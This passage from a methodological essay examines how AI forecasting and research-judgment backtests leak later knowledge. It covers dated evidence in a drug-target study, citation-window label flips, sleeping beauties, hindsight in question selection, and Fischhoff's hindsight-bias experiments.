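The test covered 2021 to 2026 and included 6,394 target–disease pairs that entered a first trial. For each pair, the researchers drew ten other targets that had already been in trials for related diseases. They tested six open-weight models under three main conditions. In the first, the model saw only descriptions of the target and the disease. In the second, it also saw the graph from the end of the year before the prediction, and in the third it saw the newest graph.

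They compared the models with a simple baseline that involves no language model. It ranks each target by the number of diseases in the same medical area for which it has already been in trials. The score is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a target that entered a trial above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for trials that began after each model's training cutoff:

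| Model | Descriptions only | Graph from the year before | Newest graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.727 | 0.731 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 0.737 | 0.721 | 0.800 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.942 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.719 | 0.728 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.749 | 0.743 | 0.851 |
| Trial-history baseline, all years | 0.754 | | |

The properly dated graph changed no model's score by more than 0.016, and none of the gains was statistically significant. The newest graph raised scores by between 0.06 and 0.22. For most targets that entered a trial, it contained a direct link recording the trial, and it contained almost no such links for targets that did not, so the models were reading the answer from the graph. Part of the gain may have come from the links' strength scores, which the newest graph displayed but the researchers had removed from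 the older graphs.

The models scored about the same on trials from before and after their training cutoffs, with an average difference of −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.021). If they had been remembering particular trials, their scores should have dropped after the cutoff. Siu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly judged which pairs were plausible, and did so about as well as a count of past trials.

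The researchers also found a leak in their own earlier version, which excluded from the comparison group any target that later entered a trial for any disease. Nobody could have applied that rule at the time, and it made the early years easier. As a result, the models seemed to get worse over the years, and so did a ranking that used no model. After the rule was corrected, the models' decline relative to the baseline was no longer significant. The descriptions were not dated either, but this probably mattered little, because models that saw only names did almost as well.

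In both the web audit and the drug-target study, evidence from before the cutoff hardly helped, and evidence from after it helped a lot. A large gain from retrieval in a backtest is therefore a reason to check the dates of the evidence. Older evidence may still be useful. Siu and colleagues took one-word answers from models of up to 70 billion parameters, with no room to reason, and stronger models might use the same evidence better. The dated graph may also have contained little useful evidence, since only 0.9% of the targets that entered trials had a recorded genetic link to the disease beforehand.

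### What a frozen snapshot leaves out

El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen snapshots, which are copies of documents saved at a known time and never updated, but they did not test them. A snapshot saved before the as-of date excludes later page edits and sidebar changes. It also gives every model the same archive, so testers can repeat the experiment. It does not prevent leaks through the search ranking or the model's pretraining, and it contains only the documents that someone chose to save.

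It also leaves out whatever researchers knew but did not publish. Pandey and colleagues note that a conversation or a talk can shape a project before it has a question anyone could search for. They asked authors which works had shaped their papers and received answers about 2,295 of them. Some authors named works that their papers did not cite. Where a paper did cite a named work and the citing text was available, a classifier judged that the text described building on that work in only 7.6% of cases. So even a complete archive of papers and citations is a poor record of what influenced their authors.

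Failed work is often missing too, because researchers don't publish it. In Li and colleagues' test on biomedical questions, GPT-6 Sol predicted a significant effect for 63 of the 104 papers that had found none. Li and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results. In the worked case, two groups might have tried the method in paper B and given up on it by June 2015. A researcher could have heard about this at a conference, but the archive would contain only the abstract that makes B look promising.

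Researchers also have tacit knowledge, such as which laboratory's results tend to hold up or how much tuning a method needs before it works. A model that judges worse than the experts of 2015 may lack this knowledge rather than judgment, and a tester cannot tell which from its score. The tester could compare the model with human experts given the same snapshot, but today's experts already know what happened next.

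## Citation studies of when importance becomes visible

Even a complete archive for June 2015 provides only the questions for a test. To grade the answers, the tester has to decide which papers proved important and how long to wait before judging them. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have tracked citations to millions of papers and found that the length of the wait matters most for the papers that end up most cited.

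### What the label stands in for

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact formally. If c_t(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in its t-th year, its impact is

I(p) = lim (N → ∞) Σ E[c_t(p)], summed over t = 1, …, N.

E[…] is the expected value, the average over all the ways the paper's reception could have gone. The correct answer for a pair is the paper with the larger I(p). Tong and colleagues prove that this comparison makes sense even if both sums grow without limit.

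Nobody can observe I(p), because it sums a paper's expected citations over every future year. Even for past years, only the actual count is known, and that count depends partly on chance. For example, a paper may have picked up fifty extra citations because a popular course happened to assign it. In practice, testers sum the actual counts up to a finite N.

The formula also equates importance with citations. *Revisiting the scientometric conceptualization of impact and its measurement* (2018) treats late citation counts as the undisputed benchmark for judging any early indicator. Studies that adopt this benchmark can show how well early citations predict late ones, but not whether either reflects the value of the work.

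### A label that flips

Right-censoring, a term from medical statistics, means reading an outcome before it is final. If a trial ends after five years and some patients are still alive, the doctors know only that these patients lived at least five years. Similarly, a paper's citation count at year two is a lower limit on its final count.

Suppose paper A from the worked case got 60 citations in its first two years and 5 a year after that, while paper B got 10 in its first two years and 20 a year after that.

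| Years since publication | Citations of A | Citations of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 10 | A |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | A |
| 5 | 75 | 70 | A |
| 6 | 80 | 90 | B |
| 8 | 90 | 130 | B |
| 10 | 100 | 170 | B |

At the common five-year horizon, A still leads, although B later overtakes it. Filtering for clear leads does not solve the problem. Tong and colleagues require a lead of at least 8 citations and 30% of the winner's count. With counts from year two or three, this pair would pass their filter with the label A. It would fail at years four to seven, then pass at year eight with the label B.

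### How well early citations predict later ones

Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici (2019), in *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations*, predicted the nine-year citation counts of 123,128 publications by Italian scientists from 2004 to 2006. They used each paper's early citations and its journal's impact factor, the average number of recent citations per paper in that journal. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation between papers that the prediction explains. For 1,113 chemical engineering papers, using the logarithm of the counts, R² was 0.25 in the year of publication, 0.46 after one year, 0.66 after two, 0.79 after three and 0.92 after five. Across 170 fields, the three-year average was about 0.8, and mathematics had the lowest value, about 0.7.

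Part of this improvement is automatic, because the nine-year count includes the early citations. If the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, these figures imply that a prediction made after one year would identify the paper with more citations at nine years in roughly 74% of random pairs. That would rise to about 80% after two years and 85% after three. Some of the twelve-month labels in PRESCIENCE would therefore probably change if citations were counted for longer, although citation rankings may settle faster for AI papers than for chemical engineering papers.

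Citation counts taken less than a year after publication give very little signal about a paper's importance. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 2 million papers from 2005 to 2020, with citations recorded for each of the first five months as well as the first five years. About 90% of the month-level labels in the training data are zero, so a system that always predicts close to zero has a small average error but does not distinguish between papers.

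Bibliometricians disagree about whether three years of citations is enough to measure a paper's impact. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes studies that found citation indicators fairly insensitive to the length of the citation window, which would justify using short windows. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) finds no reason to treat the first three to five years as a predictor of long-term impact. It cites a study of 31 years of citations in which short-term and long-term counts correlated poorly, and even more poorly for highly cited papers.

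Most papers are ordinary and their citations are easy to predict. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) studied the exceptions by following 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968 for 50 years. They sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation curves, ignoring how many citations each had. Papers in the fastest group received more than half of their 50-year total in the first two years, while the 374 papers in the slowest group received 7% of theirs in that time.

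At year two, the groups had similar citation counts. By year 50, the slowest group was the most cited, and a paper in it had about a 60% chance of being in the top tenth of the sample. The group therefore accounted for nearly half of the top tenth, though it made up 8% of the papers. The sample included only papers with at least 10 citations in their first five years, and even among these, early counts did not show which would last.

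### Why most papers fade

In *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013), Wang, Song and Barabási proposed a model of how a paper gathers citations. It has three ingredients. Papers that already have citations attract more, interest in any paper eventually fades, and some papers appeal to the research community more than others. Together these give the number of citations after time t:

c(t) = m (exp[λ Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)] − 1)

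Here m is the average length of a reference list, which they set to 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The other three parameters differ from paper to paper. Fitness, λ, measures how strongly the community responds to the paper, μ sets how soon the citations come, and σ sets how slowly interest fades. As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the formula gives the paper's "ultimate impact", its lifetime total:

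c(∞) = m (exp[λ] − 1)

In the model, a paper's eventual citation total depends only on its fitness, λ. Take two papers with λ = 1 and σ = 1, one with a typical impact time of two years and the other of six. The formula gives them about 19 and 4 citations at year two, 51 and 43 at year twenty, and the same eventual total of 51.5. A tester who used citations at year two as the label would rate the first paper far more important, although the two have equal fitness.

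The real data showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues picked papers with a fitness of about 1 from three journals of very different standing, and the papers' citation counts had converged by year 20. For papers with equal counts at year two, the counts later diverged.

They also fitted the model to the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s and predicted a range for each paper's total at year 30. The true count fell within two standard deviations of the most likely value for 93.5% of the papers. This result doesn't establish that the model can rank papers, because a wide range can contain the true count without showing which of two papers will be cited more. According to Abramo and colleagues, other researchers objected in 2014 that the model's errors were enormous and that early citations alone worked better.

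Reia and Fontanari later gave the same model ten years of data instead of five. It did better than the alternatives for the three slower groups, but its average error at year 50 for the slowest group was still about 40%. For the fastest group, the best forecast was that the papers would receive no further citations.

### Papers that sleep for decades

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot account for delayed recognition, such as the sharp rise in citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks four decades after publication. Bibliometricians call such papers sleeping beauties. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century.

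Each paper received a "beauty coefficient", B, based on a straight line from its citations in its year of publication to those in its most-cited year. For each year in between, the formula takes the gap between the line and the actual count, divides it by the actual count (or by 1 if the count is zero), and adds up the results. If a paper gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 8 citations over five years, the line runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, so B = 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. A paper whose citations climb steadily along the line has B = 0.

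The highest scores went to papers that slept for most of a lifetime:

- Hummers and Offeman's 1958 method for making graphitic oxide woke in 2007, after physicists had isolated the related material graphene.
- Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard way to simplify data, woke in 2002.
- Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics woke in 1994.

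Even Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for an index of scientific citations slept for almost 50 years.

How common delayed recognition is depends on the definition. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Stricter definitions make it look very rare. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found that only 52 of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years averaged five or more citations a year over the next two. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier estimate that 1.3 papers in 10,000 start out neglected and later become highly cited. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that a paper with no citations after ten years would probably never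 get any.

A five-year label is therefore correct for nearly every paper that nobody cites, but its few errors include some of the most important work. These errors would barely change average accuracy in a backtest, but they would matter most to a laboratory using a model to look for overlooked ideas.

It is also unclear whether a model should be penalized for missing a sleeping beauty. In 1958, nobody could have known that graphene would make graphitic oxide important. Under Tong and colleagues' definition, which uses expected citations, a model that ranked the paper low might have been right, because that outcome was so unlikely. Scoring by actual citations treats the low ranking as an error because it cannot distinguish poor judgment from bad luck.

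About 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A paper on adsorption or data fitting may attract modest attention in its own field and then become a tool in another. Ranking papers only by their reception in their own field would miss this.

In Ke and colleagues' larger database, 14% of the 14.7 million papers with a positive B had not yet fallen to half their peak annual citations, and about 60% of those peaked in the last year of data. The labels of these papers could still change. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* found that some papers once classed as sleeping beauties no longer qualified when the same method was applied to a newer database.

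### How a short horizon teaches fashion

Novel papers tend to be recognized late. The researchers write on VoxEU, an economics site, that highly novel papers become significantly more likely than others to be big hits only from the fourth year after publication, and that their advantage then grows. Moderately novel papers are less likely to be among the most cited when the citation window is shorter than five years, and they gain a significant advantage only with windows of at least nine years.

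Suppose a developer trains a model on two-year labels, and in 80 of 100 pairs the paper that leads at year two also leads at year nine. A model that always picks the two-year winner earns a reward on all 100 pairs, while one that always picks the nine-year winner earns a reward on only 80. Reinforcement learning would push the second model towards the first, making its judgment worse on the other 20 pairs.

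A model trained on early citation counts would learn to recognise work that many people are about to cite. A paper on a crowded topic has hundreds of potential citers within a year, and a ready-made tool or dataset attracts citations as soon as people download it. A paper that opens a new topic gathers citations only after other researchers move to that topic. If researchers followed the model's advice, the crowded topics would grow and collect more citations, and the next set of labels would appear to confirm the model's choices.

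Early attention agrees with the long-run record for most pairs, and a team planning next quarter's experiments may reasonably want to know what will be useful soon. The harm comes from presenting a model trained on early attention as a judge of lasting importance. The size of the effect in AI research is unknown, because the novelty study covered science in general and AI papers may gain and lose attention faster.

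### Other outcomes as labels

Citations are only one possible record of importance. The table compares the main candidates.

| Label | What it records | When a tester can read it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw citations | How often later papers mention this one | Months to decades | Large fields and older papers have an advantage; authors can cite themselves and their friends |
| Field-normalised citations | Citations relative to the average for the same field and year | Months to decades | The score depends on where someone draws the field's boundary |
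| Citation velocity | New citations per month or year | Within months | Fashionable topics score well; the rate at one moment may not last |
| Awards | A committee's opinion | At publication, or many years later | Few papers win; committees may favour famous authors |
| Journal tier | The opinion of a few editors and reviewers | On acceptance | Novel work may have trouble getting in |
| Leaderboard gains | Improvement on a benchmark | The same day | Developers can tune a method to the test; theory and new questions score nothing |
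| Replication | Whether a result holds up | Years | A true result can be trivial; researchers repeat only some studies |
| Use in products | Practical value | Years to decades | Companies keep their methods secret; price and marketing also matter |
| Historians' verdicts | Importance in the long view | Decades | There are few cases, and historians know who won |

Normalisation divides a paper's citation count by its field's average so that papers from different fields can be compared. A mathematics paper with 12 citations in a field that averages 4 scores 3, while a biomedical paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 1.5. A normalised count at year two is still as incomplete as a raw one.

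Citation velocity can reveal a change earlier than total citations. In year three of the invented pair, B receives 20 citations and A receives 5, so the yearly rate favours B three years before the total does. But a tester who measured the rate during the first two years would have confidently picked A.

Journal tier reflects short-term citations when it is based on impact factor. Garfield, who helped create the impact factor, explains in *Long-Term Vs. Short-Term Journal Impact* (1998) that it counts only citations to papers from the previous two years. He reports that editors often complained that this disadvantaged slow-moving fields. The impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* fell from 38.7 to around 30 between 1998 and about 2008, but the lifetime citations that Wang and colleagues' model predicted for a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 to 573 between 1996 and 2005. The papers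 had become slower to peak, so fewer of their citations came in the two years that count. Journal tier also shares the bias against novelty. *Bias against novelty in science*, a summary on the London School of Economics blog, reports that highly novel papers appear in journals whose impact factors are 18% lower than those of the journals that publish comparable papers.

Awards and citations are not independent, because an award advertises a paper and so brings it citations. Agreement between the two labels is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's importance than it seems. Conference awards are also given before anyone has built on the work, whereas some prizes honour papers a decade or more old, so the two kinds of award should have separate labels.

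Replication and leaderboard gains are harder to dispute than citations, but they show less. Replication establishes that a finding is true, and a benchmark score establishes that a method did better on a particular task. A research group also needs to know whether the finding or the task was worth the effort, which neither measure shows.

Use in products is the closest measure of practical value, but it takes a long time to appear. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering were application-oriented. Such work might score poorly on early citations but well on eventual use. Historians can judge such cases individually, but there are too few of these judgments to train on, and the losing side of a scientific dispute usually leaves historians less written material.

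### Remedies and what they cost

Matching the papers in each pair by field and date, as Tong and colleagues do, makes the comparison fairer, but the model then never has to compare projects from different fields, as a funder often must. Both papers may also still be too young to label reliably. In the invented pair, A and B match perfectly, but the label still flips as they age.

A fixed window, such as five years for every paper, gives all labels the same horizon but excludes papers too recent to have completed it. The database that Cao and colleagues used runs to 2025, and their newest test papers are from 2020, which is too early for a clean test of a current model. One length also does not suit every field. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) notes that mathematics needs more than three years, and one group of researchers cited in the 2015 review argues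 for at least five in space research.

Survival models can use recent papers whose citation histories are incomplete. Suppose a tester in 2025 wants to estimate the chance that a paper reaches 100 citations within five years, and has 100 papers from 2020 and 100 from 2023. Within two years of publication, 10 of the 200 papers reach 100 citations, five from each group. The tester cannot yet follow the 2023 papers further. Of the 95 remaining papers from 2020, 19 reach 100 citations between years two and five.

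Counting successes gives 29 out of 200, or 14.5%, which is too low because the 2023 papers have had only two years to reach the target. A survival model instead multiplies the chances of missing the target in each period. A paper has a 95% chance of missing it in the first two years and, if it does, an 80% chance of missing it in the next three, so the chance of reaching it within five years is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%.

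Weighting gives the same answer and suits training, where each example needs its own label. The tester drops the 95 papers from 2023 whose outcome is still unknown and, to stand in for them, gives double weight to each 2020 paper that had not reached the target by year two. The successes then add up to 10 + 2 × 19 = 48 out of a total weight of 200, which is again 24%. Dropping the unknown papers without weighting the others would give 29 out of 105, or about 28%, which is too high because it keeps the quick successes from 2023 and leaves out the rest of that year's papers.

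Both methods assume that the 2023 papers will develop as the 2020 papers did. This is doubtful in a field that is growing quickly or whose techniques go out of date faster each year. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, since a few old papers count for more. Neither method works if no paper in the data is old enough to have reached the horizon.

A tester could instead fit an ageing model like that of Wang and colleagues to the early citations and use the predicted lifetime total as the label. This allows any horizon, but the model's errors become errors in the labels. Those errors are largest for papers that gain citations slowly and eventually become famous, which are the ones the tester most wants to label correctly.

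Testers can also report results at several horizons, as Cao and colleagues do for each of the first five years. If a model picks the winner in 75% of pairs at year one but only 60% at year five, it has probably learned to predict what is fashionable. Several scores are harder to summarise than one, and a developer can advertise the most flattering unless the main horizon is fixed in advance. Training needs a single reward, so the developer still has to choose a horizon or a way to combine them. Keeping only the pairs in which the same paper leads at every horizon gives clear labels, but it removes every pair like A and B, and a model that predicts only what is fashionable would also get the remaining pairs right.

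## How hindsight enters the choice of test questions

A backtest can leak later knowledge even with a clean archive, settled labels and a model trained only on old text, because the person who chooses the questions usually knows which topics came to matter. In the worked case, a tester in 2026 chooses which two abstracts from June 2015 to show. If the tester includes paper A because it became famous, that choice gives the model a hint from after 2015.

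### Questions written from later articles

The quickest way to get thousands of questions is to have a language model write them from articles published after the as-of date. Paleka and colleagues examined a set that Dai and colleagues made this way from daily news. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street in the first days of November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions are overly specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgment.

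They also measured how well the answers could be predicted from the wording of the questions alone. They trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any documents. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where always giving the same answer would score 50%, and up to 80% of the four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%.

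Hindsight can enter a backtest of research judgment through the choice of questions. Suppose a tester has a model write questions to be answered as of June 2015, using papers published the following winter. One question might be whether a network with 152 layers will win that year's ImageNet contest in image recognition. A 152-layer network did win, but nobody writing questions in June would have picked that number.

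*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses questions with short answers instead of yes or no, which removes the bias towards yes answers. The questions still come from news articles, so they cover only events that someone reported.

### Later words in the options

The names of answer options can give away the answer. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, applied a method for detecting rising topics to old biomedical papers. The method dated the rise of sofosbuvir, a drug that cures hepatitis C, to July 2011, when all eight records of the compound in the PubMed database called it PSI-7977. A test question set in 2011 that lists "sofosbuvir" as an option reveals to the model that the compound later got far enough to receive a drug name.

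Restoring the old names takes care. An automatic annotation service had linked the abbreviation SOF to the drug, but in reproductive biology SOF refers to a fluid for growing embryos. Of the 34 records labeled with the drug at the 2011 date, 26 were unrelated to the drug.

Language models may also use later vocabulary even when given only old papers. Mao gave GPT-4.1 sixty astronomy abstracts from before 2021 and asked for the most valuable open questions. Its questions resembled the literature of 2021 to 2026 more closely than those from any other method. Mao takes this as a sign that the model had learned that literature in training. But the same closeness appeared in a later test whose outcomes came after the model's training, so some of it must come from the model's style.

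### Famous successes as test cases

Gracia's method flagged sofosbuvir up to 29 months before American regulators approved it. He concedes that a case chosen because it is famous "demonstrates nothing", since a method that flagged every compound would have flagged it too. He then checked whether a strong early signal distinguished 109 molecules that survived from 16 that failed. The AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing, although the estimate is rough with only 16 failures.

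Graphene is another example that many studies of emerging topics use, according to *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics* (2017). Hassabis's 1911 test likewise depends on a single theory that everyone knows succeeded.

Larger tests can also start from topics already known to have succeeded. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took 25 AI topics that had matured by 2024, such as large language models, and asked each system which little-noticed ideas from 2019 to 2023 had led up to them. An idea counted as a right answer only if its share of the topic's papers in 2024 was at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. A researcher in 2019 would first have had to guess that language models would matter, whereas the systems could infer this from the prompt.

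The systems still did badly, with the best scoring 10.1% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of right answers it found. This probably understates their ability, because two annotators judged 57% and 49% of a sample of the rejected answers to be plausible early signals. The scoring also leaves out 20 of the 50 lists because they had no right answers, and the prompt always requires at least ten ideas, so a system gets no credit for recognising that there was nothing to find.

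Hindsight can affect even the choice of field. Mao chose the atmospheres of distant planets partly because the James Webb Space Telescope began delivering data during the years used for scoring. Questions from a field without a new instrument might have scored lower.

### Failures that drop out

Investors call a related problem survivorship bias. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) gives the example of an investor who tests a strategy only on the companies now in an Indian stock index. This leaves out 1,185 of the 1,437 companies that belonged to the index during the test period, including those that went bankrupt. The strategy appears to return 26.2% a year, but it returns 21.2% when every company is included.

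Question writers similarly overlook failures. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes how picking topics by news volume produces few questions about bankrupt firms. Researchers stop publishing on ideas they abandon, and survey writers then have little reason to mention them. Yet such declines are common. Gracia found that 9.4% of the biomedical topics he tracked lost at least 30% of their yearly papers within about three years, while only 1.4% tripled and reached 100 papers a year. A tester listing topics from memory would probably name more topics that grew than topics that declined.

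### Questions that exist because something happened

The answer to the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday could be inferred because only one answer could already be known. Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in published sets of forecasting questions. One set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024. One of these was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of the questions in another set were trivial for the same reason.

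The flaw distorts scores even if the model never reasons about it. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, examined 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus. The deadlines for 35 of them were still in the future, so those events could have resolved only by happening. Including them raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, which made sound forecasts look too low.

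Hindsight can easily bias the choice of questions about open research problems. If a tester in 2026 asks whether each conjecture on a list will be proved by 2035 and keeps only the questions whose answers are already known, nearly all the answers will be yes, because a conjecture that is still open could be proved before the deadline.

### What a balanced test hides

A test can include both successes and failures but in the wrong proportions. Suppose researchers could have pursued 1,000 directions in a given year, and 20 of them later mattered. A judge correctly identifies 80% of these winners and mistakes 20% of the other directions for winners. The tester could give the judge the 20 winners and 20 of the others, or all 1,000 directions.

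| | Balanced test | Full pool |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that mattered | 20 | 20 |
| Directions that did not | 20 | 980 |
| Winners the judge flags | 16 | 16 |
| Others the judge flags | 4 | 196 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flagged directions that mattered | 80% | 7.5% |

The judge is equally skilled in both columns. In the full pool, 7.5% of the directions it flags matter, almost four times the 2% that random picks would achieve, so it is useful for making a shortlist. But if a laboratory funded all 212 flagged directions, 196 would come to nothing. For half of the flagged directions to matter, the judge would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 1.6%. Accuracy does not show the problem, because a judge that flags nothing is 98% accurate on the full pool.

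Pairs of papers, as in the worked case, are balanced by design because each pair has exactly one winner. Results on such pairs measure how well a model ranks papers, but not how many of the papers it recommends would turn out to matter.

Gracia's figures show how much the comparison group matters. His method named 20 topics a year for six years, and 85 of the 120 became winners. Random picks would have produced 1.8 winners on average if drawn from all the topics he tracked, and 26.7 if drawn from the method's preselected candidates. Its advantage is about 47-fold by the first comparison and 3.2-fold by the second. Both figures need caution because Gracia developed the method knowing these outcomes and his company has not published how it works.

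### Why high scores may not carry over

Paleka and colleagues argue that a good benchmark score may be a poor guide to forecasting in real use, even when nothing leaks. One reason is that the Brier score, where lower is better, gives little weight to rare events. They imagine a test where half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but is clueless on the toss-ups averages 0.125. One that is clueless about the rare events but somewhat better on the toss-ups averages about 0.10. Important research directions are rare events, so a model that is worse at predicting them could get the better average.

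Another reason is that many outcomes depend on a shared cause. In 2015, for example, the success of many research ideas depended on whether neural networks would keep improving as they grew. A model could do very well in a backtest from that year by predicting that they would, without having good research judgment. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own as-of date, so that one lucky guess doesn't determine every result.

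A benchmark's questions can also be concentrated in one subject. In ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting benchmark, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions come from one database of armed conflicts and follow two templates. Skill at these may not transfer to other subjects. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that fixing such flaws would lower the published scores, and that flaws affecting all models might leave their ranking unchanged.

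### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy for early resolution is to keep only questions whose deadline has passed, whatever the answer. This also removes sound questions, especially those with distant deadlines.

A tester can write questions from the as-of archive alone. Mao requires every question to cite the older papers behind it, and a program rejects any question that cites a later one. But the field may never settle these questions. In a larger run of the astronomy test, later papers fully answered only 15% of the 125 questions that a language model wrote. The rule also doesn't stop writers from using what they already know about later work.

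Question writers are blind to outcomes only if they write the questions before the outcomes exist. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025 and kept 1,499 after strict filtering. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were well formed. When they checked the answers in January 2026, 29% were yes, close to the rate on Metaculus. But the questions covered mostly policy, markets and world affairs, and they had to resolve within three months, whereas a label based on five years of citations would take five years to collect.

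Sampling test questions from a complete list of topics includes the ones that never became popular. *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics* (2021) follows the concepts added between 2001 and 2010 to MeSH, the official vocabulary for indexing biomedical papers, and records how popular each became. Even this list is selective, because a topic is added only once someone decides it deserves a name. Five topics that Gracia checked were added between one and seven years after his method detected their rise.

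Complete lists also take a lot of labeling, since at a 2% success rate a tester must label 5,000 directions to find 100 winners. Once the labels exist, weighting can shorten the test. In the example above, the tester could use all 20 winners and a random 98 of the 980 others, counting each of the 98 ten times. The judge would wrongly flag about 20 of the 98, which count as about 200, so the estimate comes out close to 7.5% with 118 questions instead of 1,000. This estimate is noisier, because a few flags more or fewer among the 98 would shift it noticeably.

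A test with matched controls pairs each winner with a similar research direction that did not take off. The two have to match on traits that could reveal the answer, such as age. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) compares new topics with ones established before 2000, so a method could succeed by telling new from old. The tester must also choose the controls without using later outcomes. Siu and colleagues broke this rule when they initially excluded drug targets that later entered trials.

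Baselines show how much of a score a system can get without research judgment. Mao also scores questions built from random old papers with a fixed template. The small classifier that Paleka and colleagues trained is a similar check on wording. Both are easy to run, but a random baseline is informative only if it draws on the same pool of papers as the model.

### Surprises

Some developments after June 2015 were impossible to foresee at the time, and it seems unfair to mark a model down for missing them. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes only outcomes that a reader could have inferred from the evidence of the time. This prevents a test from rewarding lucky guesses, but it also removes the cases in which even good judgment fails.

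Suppose that 12 of the 20 winners were foreseeable and 8 were surprises, and that a model identifies 11 of the foreseeable winners and one of the surprises. It scores 92% on a test limited to foreseeable winners, although it found only 60% of all the winners, so a laboratory relying on the 92% would overestimate the model's ability to identify them.

Testers can avoid some of this conflict by keeping the surprises in the full pool and asking for probabilities. If a model gives 800 directions a 1% chance each and 8 of them turn out to matter, it has judged them correctly, even though it predicted none of the 8. If testers remove those 8 as unforeseeable, a model that gave all 800 no chance would look better than the first. Testers can report results for foreseeable winners separately, but they still have to decide which winners were foreseeable when they already know how everything turned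 out.

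## Experiments on hindsight in people

Someone who knows which papers from 2015 became important tends to overrate how easy it was to tell at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have measured it in controlled experiments since the 1970s. The bias affects testers when they decide which past successes a model should have foreseen. Measuring it requires a comparison group of similar people who do not know the outcome, which testers of language models usually lack.

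### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event few of them would know. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It contained facts that favoured each side. For example, the Gurkhas were few but fought bravely on their own ground, and the British officers learned caution only after defeats.

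Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four read the same passage with an extra sentence that gave one of four outcomes as what had really happened. Three of these four groups therefore read a false report. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been in the light of the passage. For the war, students who answered in English gave these average probabilities:

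| Outcome | Students who read no report | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. That gave him 24 reported outcomes, and in all 24 cases the students who had read the report thought the outcome more likely than the students who had not. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

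He called this effect creeping determinism, the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. He contrasted it with philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Creeping determinism affects people who do not hold that belief, and they do not notice that their judgment has changed.

The reports also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for students without a report and 4.11 for those who had read of a Gurkha victory. A tester who knows that paper A won may similarly see a sentence in its abstract as an early sign of its success.

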